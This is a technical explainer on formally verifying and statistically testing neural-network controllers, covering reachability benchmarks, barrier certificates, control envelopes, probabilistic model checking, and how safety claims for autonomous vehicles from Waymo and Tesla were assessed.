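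Nobody has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The plant and controller are fairly simple, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. A narrow margin at the start probably contributes. At its closest and fastest permitted start, the craft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a small error makes the enclosure overlap the unsafe region. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

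The solved problems are small. No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Many starting sets are also narrow. The quadrotor always starts perfectly level and without rotation. Open-loop tools can handle far larger networks, but they don't have to use the result of each time step as the input to the next.

Progress over the past year was modest too. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which used the same 12 benchmarks and added a fifth tool, NNV. The four returning tools had nearly the same verified, falsified and unknown results as before, though JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Training can also make a controller easier to verify, as two navigation controllers in the competition show.

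### Steering a spacecraft

Space missions are a natural application, because their equations of motion are well known and nobody can correct a manoeuvre in time. The usual check is to simulate many flights from random starting points, which leaves some cases untested, as any set of test runs does. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), which describes the project behind Evans and Armellin's method, gives this limitation as the reason for the work.

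Evans and Armellin trained a network with five hidden layers of 32 neurons each to steer a spacecraft to a target in orbit as quickly as possible. The network takes position and velocity in a plane and outputs the direction of thrust. They put the network into the equations of motion and computed degree-four polynomials that map each starting position to the state at closest approach. Because flight times vary, they followed each flight to its closest approach, for at most four hours, rather than to one fixed time.

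A polynomial is accurate only near the point it is computed around. Whenever the estimated error was too large, the program cut the starting region in two and computed a new polynomial for each half. With polynomials of degree four, halving a range divides the error bound by 32, so few cuts are needed. The starting position could vary by ±55 metres along one axis and ±150 metres along the other, and the program covered this region with 35 pieces.

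Evans and Armellin then bounded each polynomial with interval arithmetic. They counted a piece as safe if a combined measure of remaining distance and speed, scaled to tolerances of 5 metres and 0.01 m/s, was at most 1. Thirty pieces passed, covering 92.2% of the starting region. The other five lay towards one edge, where the highest bound was 2.33.

Evans and Armellin also tested a larger network on a flight from Earth to Mars that takes about three years. The limit applied to the craft's speed relative to Mars when it enters the region where the planet's gravity dominates. They set it 10% above 296 m/s, the highest such speed in 10,000 simulated optimal flights. This time the program needed 478 pieces. In two directions, the slightest deviation from the planned start put the craft in a piece that failed, and they conclude that the controller is arguably inadequate.

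These results are useful, but they are not rigorous proofs. A Taylor model needs a guaranteed remainder, whereas Evans and Armellin estimate theirs by fitting a curve to the sizes of the polynomial's terms and extrapolating to the next degree. This estimate is probably accurate for smooth functions on small pieces, but it could be too small for a network with a narrow spike in its output. The failed pieces should also be classed as "unknown" rather than "unsafe" until someone finds an actual flight that misses the target.

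### Cooling water at CERN

At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, cooling towers supply water to the equipment of its largest accelerator. The controller chooses each tower's operating mode and fan speed, and has to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible. A standard method, model predictive control, simulates the tower's near future and searches for the best commands before every decision. This requires too much computation for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged computer with limited processing power that runs most industrial plants, so engineers trained a small neural network to imitate the method.

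Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, checked a preliminary version with three temperature inputs and four hidden layers of eight neurons. They wrote six properties. One required the fan to run at 60% to 100% of full speed whenever the network selects ventilation. Another required the network not to leave ventilation mode when all the temperatures rise.

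They found counterexamples to both. Running the fan-speed counterexample on a simulated PLC confirmed that the network broke the rule. A tool that checks PLC code took 41 minutes to check this property, and a general SMT solver took 17. The specialised network verifier nnenum handled the queries it supports in under a second, but it couldn't check this property because it accepts only one output and the property involves two.

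Exhaustive testing, the simplest method, was faster than the PLC tool and the SMT solver. With inputs limited to steps of a tenth of a degree, the team tested all 273,921 combinations in under five minutes, which is as good as a proof for those inputs. With steps of a hundredth of a degree, the same test would take just over three days, and each additional sensor would multiply the time.

All six properties concern the network alone, and none requires the water to stay within its temperature limits, which is the tower's purpose. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues name closed-loop properties as future work. CERN's slides on the project, *BE ICS activities*, stress that the network was not yet in use.

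Fink, Adiego and colleagues review methods for that next step in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*. They rate reachability over a fixed number of steps as moderately scalable, and much more so than general-purpose model checking. They also warn that the plant's equations, and any processing before or after the network, must suit the chosen kind of set. The cooling tower makes this difficult because it behaves differently in each mode. If one set of temperatures could lead the network to choose either of two modes, a tool has to follow both.

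The networks are also getting more complex. *A Deep Learning Approach to HVAC Control Systems* (Hovaldt Højrup, 2026) compared several designs for a ventilation system at CERN, and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, performed best. It needed about 460 times less computing time than model predictive control and kept temperatures within their limits for a simulated week. This was a closed-loop test, which the cooling-tower study lacked, but it was only a single run. It is hard to compute bounds on a transformer's outputs, so the design that performed best may also be the hardest to verify.

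## Proving safety with no time limit

A cooling tower runs day and night, but a reachability proof ends at its time horizon, and a machine can pass such a check and fail soon afterwards. Suppose the distance sensor of the robot that rolls towards a wall reads one centimetre too long. The robot then commands a speed of d − 0.49 instead of d − 0.5, and its next gap is 0.5 · d + 0.245. From 1 metre, the closest permitted start, the gap in metres goes

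1, 0.745, 0.618, 0.554, 0.522, 0.506, 0.498.

A check over five decisions, or 2.5 seconds, returns "verified". On the sixth decision the robot breaks its half-metre limit.

A longer horizon would expose this fault, but real machines run for hours. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, notes that over-approximation in practice limits guarantees to seconds at most, too short for a flight of several hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, make the same point about cruise control, which must be safe however long the trip is.

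### Sets that a machine never leaves

An invariant is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves after entering. If an invariant contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe state, the machine stays safe forever. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set. Errors do not build up because the calculation never feeds one step's result into the next.

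A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function B of the state, which is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. Let g(x) be the state that follows x after one decision, with controller and plant combined. B must meet three conditions:

- **Start:** B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state x.
- **Unsafe:** B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- **Step:** if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

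The start condition ensures that B is at or below zero when the machine starts. The step condition keeps it there after one decision, therefore after two, and so on indefinitely. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the machine never reaches one.

For the robot with an accurate sensor, B(d) = 0.5 − d works. It lies between −1.5 and −0.5 for the permitted starts, and it is positive for every gap below half a metre. From any gap of at least 0.5 metres, the next gap is 0.5 · d + 0.25, so

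B(next gap) = 0.5 − (0.5 · d + 0.25) = 0.5 · (0.5 − d) = 0.5 · B(d).

Half of a zero or negative number is also zero or negative, so the step condition holds and the robot never breaks its limit. Interval calculations needed more than 32,000 pieces to prove that the robot stays within its limit for five seconds.

With the faulty sensor, B(next gap) = 0.5 · B(d) + 0.005, which is positive when d is 0.5, so the step condition fails. The function 0.49 − d meets the start and step conditions, which proves that the robot with this sensor never gets closer than 49 centimetres. An engineer who wants the full half-metre can change the network's bias from −0.5 to −0.51.

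Many tools describe a machine as moving continuously instead of in steps. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use the usual step condition for this case: wherever B is exactly zero, it must be falling. In symbols,

∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0,

where f(x) is the velocity of the state and ∇B(x) lists the slopes of B in each direction. A continuous path cannot get from negative to positive values without passing through zero, so it is enough to guard the border. A machine that moves in steps can jump over the border, as the robot with the spike does, which is why the discrete version has to cover the whole set.

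### Safe and stable are different claims

A robot with a dead battery satisfies all three barrier conditions. To prove that a machine also settles at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Li and colleagues require it to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x).

For the robot, the target is the half-metre line and V(d) = (d − 0.5)² works. The robot halves its distance from the line at each decision, so V drops to a quarter of its previous value and κ is 0.75. The robot with the dead battery fails because its V stays the same.

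Stability does not imply safety either. Suppose a different robot can reverse, and commands a speed of 3 · (d − 0.5). Starting 2 metres from the wall, it moves at 4.5 m/s. According to its equation, it is 0.25 metres beyond the wall at the next decision and back at 0.875 metres in front of it at the one after. Its distance from the half-metre line also halves each time, but it alternates between the two sides of the line. The same V falls at the same rate for both robots and so proves both stable, even though the second one drives into the wall.

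A Lyapunov function can sometimes prove safety as well. For any fixed level ρ, the machine can never leave the set where V(x) ≤ ρ. If such a set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, V − ρ is a barrier certificate. This doesn't work for the robot, because a set that includes a gap of 2 metres also includes a position 1 metre beyond the wall.

α,β-CROWN can check a Lyapunov function V only over boxes of states, but sets of the form V(x) < ρ are usually curved. Requiring V to fall everywhere in a box around such a set would often reject a valid function. Li and colleagues therefore check that, for every state in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by enough and the next state is still in the box. Without the last requirement, the machine could jump to an unchecked state. Near the target, V and the amount it falls both approach zero, so even slightly loose bounds make the proof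 fail. For continuous motion, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and prove that the machine enters this region and stays there.

### Finding a certificate

B was easy to guess for the robot, but guessing rarely works for a machine with several state variables. The classical alternative is sum-of-squares programming. The engineer assumes that B is a polynomial with unknown coefficients, so each barrier condition requires that some polynomial is never negative. This is hard to check directly, but it holds whenever the polynomial is a sum of squares. For example, d² − 2d + 2 is never negative because it equals (d − 1)² + 1². A computer can search efficiently for coefficients that turn the required polynomials into sums of squares.

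Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues point out in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) that the method generally needs the plant, the commands and B all to be polynomials, and that someone has to choose which powers and products B may contain. A ReLU network is not a polynomial. Kranzlmüller and colleagues add that the search is numerical, so its result still needs a formal check.

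A second neural network can also serve as B. The usual way to train one is a loop:

1. Train B until it meets the conditions at a sample of states.
2. Search the whole region for a state where B violates a condition.
3. If there is one, add it to the sample and train again. If the search proves that there is none, B is a certificate.

The sample only guides the training, and the proof comes entirely from the search. The search also takes the most computation. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods do it with SMT solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks.

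Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the proof into the training. In each round, they bound B over whole sets of states, represented as zonotopes, and use these bounds to compute the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss reaches zero only when the bounds prove all three conditions, so no separate search is needed. They tried this on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, training ten times on each from different random weights. The table compares some of their average times with those of FOSSIL, which uses the loop above, and PRoTECT, which uses sums of squares.

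| Equations of the system | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s, 7 of 10 runs | 7.7 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s, 8 of 10 runs | 67.8 s |
| Polynomial (Darboux) | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s, 9 of 10 runs | No certificate |
| Polynomial (Lyapunov) | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 16.9 s |
| Non-polynomial (Exponential) | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | Cannot handle it |
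| Non-polynomial (Ratschan) | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | Cannot handle it |

Set-based training succeeded in every run and was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems. The form of the equations affected running time more than the number of variables did, since the slowest case had only two. The results are encouraging, but the systems are fixed equations with no neural controller, which would add its own errors to the bounds. The largest system also had only nine variables, while a robot arm with six joints has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint.

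Vertovec and colleagues keep the separate check but use bound propagation, which they extended to cover the slopes of B as well as its values. They divide the region into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and split any that remain undecided. Their six test systems have two to four state variables. For two certificates with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the check took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. For a certificate with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the check took 145 seconds and dReal timed out. The slowest check examined three million regions in 36 minutes on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory.

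They verify a control barrier function. Its step condition is weaker because it requires only that, in every state of the invariant, at least one permitted command keeps the machine inside. The proof shows that a safe command always exists, but not that a particular neural controller will issue it. Someone still has to prove that, or add a runtime monitor that replaces unsafe commands.

Certificates are harder to find for systems with random disturbances. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates for these systems with guarantees over the entire region, but this kind of training is still limited to five dimensions.

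### Proving a rule, then checking the network against it

For many machines, control engineers worked out long ago which commands are safe. Teuber and colleagues reuse that knowledge. Their method starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines all the permitted commands in each state. The wall robot already has one, since it is safe at any speed from zero up to 2 · (d − 0.5). The method has three steps:

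1. Prove that every controller that obeys the envelope keeps the machine safe for ever. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about programs that combine decisions with equations of motion, and a theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks it.
2. Derive from the envelope a formula that states which commands are allowed in which states.
3. Use an open-loop tool to check that the network's commands satisfy the formula in every state of the invariant.

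Teuber and colleagues prove that the envelope's guarantee then also holds for the network. For the robot, the invariant is d ≥ 0.5. At the highest permitted speed, the gap t seconds after a decision is d − 2t · (d − 0.5). This is at least 0.5 for any t up to half a second, so the robot is also safe between decisions. The network passes because it commands half the permitted speed. If engineers retrain the network, they repeat only the last step.

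Most envelopes are curved, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. For example, a car that closes on another at speed v and can brake at a rate b needs a gap of at least v²/(2b), which is quadratic in v. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N3V, encloses the curves between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to the verifier nnenum. N3V then tests each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. This test is quick because the network is a single linear function in the region around each counterexample, which leaves only its few inputs as unknowns. With enough time, the procedure gives a definite answer for any ReLU network.

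In a cruise control study, N3V took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its counterexamples. The guarantee covers trips of any length, but it still assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. The competition's benchmark lasts only five seconds but includes a lead car that brakes.

The largest study concerned networks similar to VerticalCAS, which advise pilots to climb or descend. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. Teuber and colleagues used a published envelope for collision avoidance to check eight of the networks in encounters with another aircraft in level flight, for height differences of up to 8,000 feet. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories are safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six are unsafe. For each of these, N3V mapped every faulty region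 in 3.7 to 5.5 hours, finding between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one case, the system reverses an earlier advisory to climb and orders a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

The two proofs exclude the advisory "clear of conflict", although a system that fails to warn when it should is also dangerous. Both networks also had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

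A third study shows that testing can miss unsafe behavior. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind, and it performed very well on average. They discovered only by verifying it with N3V that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

The aircraft networks, with 270 neurons, were the largest that N3V had verified. Comparable work on safety with no time limit had not gone beyond 30 neurons. Mitsch proposes also using the envelope during training, by rewarding the network for keeping a margin from the envelope's edge. That would probably leave fewer faults for the final check to find, but Mitsch reports no experiments on the proposal.

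### Doses of an antibiotic

*Vancomycert* divides the work in a similar way for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too much of the drug damages the kidneys, and too little fails to cure the infection. The network's inputs are the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit L.

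After a dose, the concentration rises as the body absorbs the drug and then falls as the body eliminates it. If p is the peak that one unit of the drug adds, the network has to satisfy

c + p · dose(c) ≤ L

for every current concentration c from 0 to L. This is enough for any number of doses, provided that each dose passes its peak before the next one. The drug from earlier doses can then only decline, while the new dose adds at most p · dose(c), so the total is still within the limit when the network next decides. For instance, if the body absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and eliminates it at 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours, well within the 12.

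The body's response is a curve over time, but the condition on the network is linear, so an ordinary verifier, Marabou, can check it on the network itself, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms that the condition implies safety for any patient and any number of doses. The Marabou check, however, uses constants for one patient's body, and covers ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms.

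The study is a good demonstration of the method, but the controller is not ready for patients. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, and more accurate models exist. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and nobody has evaluated how well the network treats infections. A network that gave almost no drug would also meet the condition. The total in the theorem as written counts only drug that the controller has given, so it omits any drug already in the blood at the start, which influences the first dose. The same argument would cover that drug if its concentration were already falling. The Rocq proof uses Marabou's result without checking it, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

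### When no certificate turns up

All these methods need equations for the plant and a precisely defined set of unsafe states. The table lists what else people have to supply and the largest successful case described above.

| Route | What people must supply | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares programming | Polynomial equations and a choice of terms for B | 8 state variables |
| Training a neural certificate | A suitable design for the certificate network | 9 state variables |
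| Checking a trained control barrier function | A candidate that is already correct | 4 state variables at most, 512 neurons in the certificate |
| Control envelope | A proved envelope, from the literature or an expert | 270 neurons in the controller |
| Purpose-built proof, as in Vancomycert | An invariant found by hand and a proof in Rocq | 192 hidden neurons in the controller |

If a search for a barrier certificate fails, the machine may still be safe. In principle, every safe machine that moves in steps has a barrier certificate. One is the function B that is 0 for each state the machine can reach from a permitted start and 1 for every other state. This function meets all three conditions, but writing it down requires knowing every reachable state, which is the original problem. When a search fails on a safe machine, the chosen kind of function was too simple, the bounds were too loose,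 or the time was too short.

The robot with the spike between 1.5002 and 1.5008 metres is an example. If it starts between 1 and 1.4 metres, it never meets the spike and is perfectly safe. But no straight-line function can prove this. Such a function would have to be negative or zero at every permitted start and positive below half a metre, which makes it negative at 1.5005 metres as well, and from there the robot hits the wall. A quadratic function succeeds:

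B(d) = (d − 0.5) · (d − 1.4).

It is zero or negative only from 0.5 to 1.4 metres, and the robot never leaves that range.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the design of the certificate network. For the four-variable linear system, the simplest design succeeded in every run, while the deepest succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs, depending on the settings. For the Exponential system, the simplest design never succeeded, while the deepest succeeded in at most 90% of runs. Both systems are safe, but a team that tried only one design could easily have failed to prove it.

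A counterexample to the step condition is a state from which the machine would leave the proposed invariant, such as 1.5005 metres for the straight-line function. Even a definite counterexample does not show that the machine is unsafe, because the machine may never reach that state. Similarly, a network that breaks its envelope may be safe if the envelope is stricter than necessary.

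## Bounding the probability of failure by model checking and testing

Some machines have no barrier certificate because they can fail. The brakes on a shuttle that carries parts across a factory floor occasionally fail, so nobody can prove that the shuttle will never hit a person. The engineer has to make the weaker claim that the probability of a collision over a given period is at most some value. Probabilistic model checking computes this probability from a model of the shuttle and its surroundings, while testing estimates it from trials.

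### A factory shuttle

In each cycle of the shuttle's work, a person is near its path with probability 0.1. The decision model then brakes, and braking fails with probability 0.01. If it does, an emergency stop takes over, which fails with probability 0.05. A collision requires all three events, so its probability per cycle is

0.1 · 0.01 · 0.05 = 0.00005.

The specification allows a 1% chance of a collision in 1,000 cycles. The probability of completing all 1,000 cycles without a collision is 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95.1%, so the shuttle exceeds the limit with a 4.9% chance of a collision. The chance reaches 1% after only about 200 cycles, and a collision is practically certain if the shuttle runs for long enough, so any limit on the probability of a collision needs a time horizon.

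So far the decision model has had nothing to decide. Suppose it can also pass people at half speed, where braking fails only once in 1,000 times. The shuttle is now a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. The risk depends on which speed the decision model chooses. (Work on MDPs calls a decision model a policy.) Once the engineer fixes a trained policy inside the MDP, each state has only one action, and what remains is a Markov chain, in which every move from state to state has a known probability. The chance r(s, k) of reaching a bad state from state s within k steps is then

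r(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · r(s′, k − 1),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. For a bad state r is always 1, and for any other state r(s, 0) is 0. A model checker works through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the time horizon.

| Shuttle | Risk per cycle | Risk over 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that always chooses full speed | 0.00005 | 4.9% |
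| Policy that slows down near people | 0.000005 | 0.5% |
| Full speed, with an emergency stop that fails with probability 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.995% |
| Full speed, with an emergency stop that fails half the time when the brakes have failed | 0.0005 | 39% |

The last row shows how much a wrong input can change the result. Oil on the floor might make the brakes and the emergency stop fail together, and an engineer who had tested the emergency stop only on a dry floor would have computed a risk of 4.9% instead of 39%. Even careful measurements leave some uncertainty. If the figure of 0.01 comes from 10 failures in 1,000 braking tests, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.018, and the risk over 1,000 cycles anywhere from 2.4% to 8.7%. In this case, the verdict is the same at both ends of that range.

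### Model checking a trained network

*COOL-MC*, a tool by Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), does this for neural networks. It connects a standard training environment to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. According to Gross and Spieker, who used it for the taxi that must not run out of fuel, COOL-MC builds the Markov chain one state at a time. It queries the network for its action in the starting state, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. Storm then computes the probability that the property holds in this chain.

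COOL-MC only runs the network and doesn't have to bound its neurons, so the network's size matters much less than in methods based on bound propagation, and a transformer is no harder to check than a ReLU network. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of states, which was 206 in the proof about the taxi. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a model with hundreds of states. Storm can check a model that small without COOL-MC, but larger environments have too many states for an exhaustive analysis. Building only the part of the model that the policy can reach delays this problem but doesn't remove it. A robot arm with 12 state variables, each rounded to 100 values, has 10²⁴ states, and a policy would have to avoid nearly all of them for the check to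 be feasible.

The rounding also changes the claim, because the computed probability applies to the rounded model. The analysis must also evaluate the trained policy itself. Rieder and colleagues, who built the shield for a car on a three-lane highway, define a state's risk as the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve. For the shuttle this is 0.5%, which shows that a safe enough policy exists, but the trained network may still be the one that always chooses full speed.

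### Searching for failures

When a machine has too many states to list, or its only description is a simulator, engineers have to run trials. The quickest way to learn from a simulator is to search for failures, which is called falsification. A falsification tool runs a simulation, measures the margin by which the machine met its specification, and uses the result to choose the next run.

Suppose the robot that rolls towards a wall could have anything from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds between decisions. If it starts 1 metre away and decides every 0.5 seconds, it is 0.75 metres from the wall at its next decision, which is 0.25 metres over the limit. With 0.75 seconds between decisions, this margin falls to 0.125 metres. A longer interval seems to reduce the margin, so the tool tries 1.25 seconds on its third run, and the robot ends up 0.375 metres from the wall, which violates the specification.

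The search relies on the margin to guide it towards failures, but for the robot with the narrow spike just above 1.5 metres, the margin leads it away from the fault. After any fixed number of ordinary decisions, the margin is smallest for robots that started close to the wall, so the tool concentrates on starts near 1 metre. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't prove that the robot is safe. The search also doesn't yield a failure probability, because the tool picks runs for being dangerous rather than at random. If 30 of 100 such runs end in a collision, the failure rate in ordinary use could still be one in a million.

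### Simulating rare events

Random runs give a probability of failure, but they are inefficient when failures are rare. The full-speed shuttle collides once every 20,000 cycles on average. Estimating that rate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 collisions, or about 2 million simulated cycles.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for this. Suppose the engineer raises all three of the shuttle's probabilities to 0.5. One simulated cycle in eight now ends in a collision. Each collision counts only as much as it is less likely in reality than in the simulation:

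(0.1 / 0.5) · (0.01 / 0.5) · (0.05 / 0.5) = 0.0004.

About 87 collisions will occur in 700 cycles. Multiplying that number by 0.0004 and dividing by 700 gives the same estimate, 0.00005, with the same typical error of 10%, but requires only 700 cycles instead of 2 million.

Another technique, splitting, keeps the simulator's probabilities unchanged and restarts the simulation from states partway to a failure. The engineer might run 1,000 cycles and save the states from the 100 or so in which a person is near. From these states, 10,000 further runs give about 100 brake failures, and from those, 2,000 runs give about 100 collisions. Multiplying the three proportions gives the estimated probability of a collision. This takes 13,000 runs, where plain simulation would need about 700,000 for the same precision. Splitting suits simulators whose internal probabilities the engineer can't change, as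 long as they can save a state and resume from it.

Both techniques can miss a kind of failure that nobody thought of. If the shuttle sometimes overlooks a person altogether, it hits them even if its brakes work. An engineer who raised only the three original probabilities might never see this happen in 700 cycles, and the estimate would be too low with no sign of the error.

### How much a clean record proves

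Often there are no failures to count at all. Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p is implausible if it would make such a clean record very unlikely, and the usual threshold is 5%. At the threshold,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

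p ≈ 3/n.

A run of n trials without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such runs would contain no failures. To show a failure rate below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials if none fail, and more if any do.

| Failures seen | Bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show one in a million |
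|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |

The tester has to set the number of trials in advance. A tester who keeps going after each failure until the results look good will get a bound that is too low. The trials also have to be independent, since a million repeats of the same trip past the same stationary worker are closer to one trial than to a million.

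Testing alone is impractical for the strictest limits. An airliner's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure to verify, or about 340,000 years of flight. The shuttle's limit would take about 300,000 failure-free cycles, which is seven months at one cycle a minute. A model can reduce the number of trials. If people are near in one cycle out of ten, the shuttle meets its limit when the brakes and the emergency stop each fail at most once in 100 times. Showing this takes about 300 failure-free trials of the brakes and 300 of the emergency stop in conditions where the brakes have failed, or 600 in total instead of 300,000. However, the confidence that both bounds hold drops to about 90%, and the argument now relies on the model's account of how collisions happen.

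### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, where Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. RAND, the research organisation that employed them, puts US road deaths in 2013 at 32,719 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without causing a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and in 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Less serious outcomes take much less driving to test. There were 77 reported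 injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car does no worse.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that regulation would have to adapt as evidence came in. Ten years later, one fleet has driven almost the required distance. Waymo reports about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The difference is too large to be explained by chance.

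Independent figures support the same conclusion. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage insurance claims than the general driving population and 86% fewer than drivers of the latest models.

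This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers in the areas where the cars operate. But it isn't the failure-free record that Kalra and Paddock described, and the comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not establish the death rate. The record also came from a service that was already carrying passengers, so it can justify expanding a fleet but could not have justified putting the first driverless car on the road.

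### When a result does not carry over

A bound from trials holds for the conditions in which the trials took place. If the shuttle's testers work at night, when a person is near in only one cycle out of 100, they will measure a tenth of the daytime risk. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, so their record is weak evidence of how safe they would be on a country lane. Even within the mapped cities, an average can hide a problem. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in the insurance institute's study, Austin was the one city where Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers did.

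Simulators add an error that more runs can't reduce. Suppose 3 million simulated trials produce no failure, but the simulator's failure rate could differ from the real one by up to one in 1,000. The bound on the real rate is then one in a million plus one in 1,000, and a billion more runs would hardly change it. Only comparisons with real trials can reduce the one in 1,000, which is why approval rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. Simulated camera images are a particular concern because they may lack the glare and dirt that cause real perception errors.

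Software updates raise a similar problem, because the old trials tested a model that is no longer in use. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and a fault as narrow as the wall robot's spike would not show up in a quick comparison of the two versions. Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero. A proof is easier to renew, because Teuber and colleagues only have to repeat the open-loop check, which took about 20 minutes for each of the two aircraft networks that passed. In practice, developers reuse some of their old evidence, which is defensible if they can show which behaviour the update did not change.

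### Tesla's statistics and the Dutch approval

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's system for steering, braking and accelerating while a driver supervises and must be ready to take over. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. In June, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had sent RDW a link to its own safety statistics when it applied. After the approval, Tesla claimed in a presentation sent to Swedish regulators that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives.

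Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted called the data misleading marketing. They objected that Tesla had compared crashes severe enough to set off its cars' airbags with a US rate that includes much milder ones. The average US car is also far older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features. The figure of 32,000 lives is based on replacing every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla. The safety engineer Phil Koopman had already dismissed similar figures from 2025 as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

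Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, but it defends its method on its website. It says it took its US average from a government sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, because these are closest in severity to its own "major collisions". It concedes that the method involves unavoidable assumptions that could skew the average either way. Tesla considers the US average only as support for a more direct comparison between Teslas using FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves, both of which it records in the same way. The severity argument is only partly convincing, since a car can need towing even if no airbag went off. But Tesla is right that the comparison within its own fleet is better.

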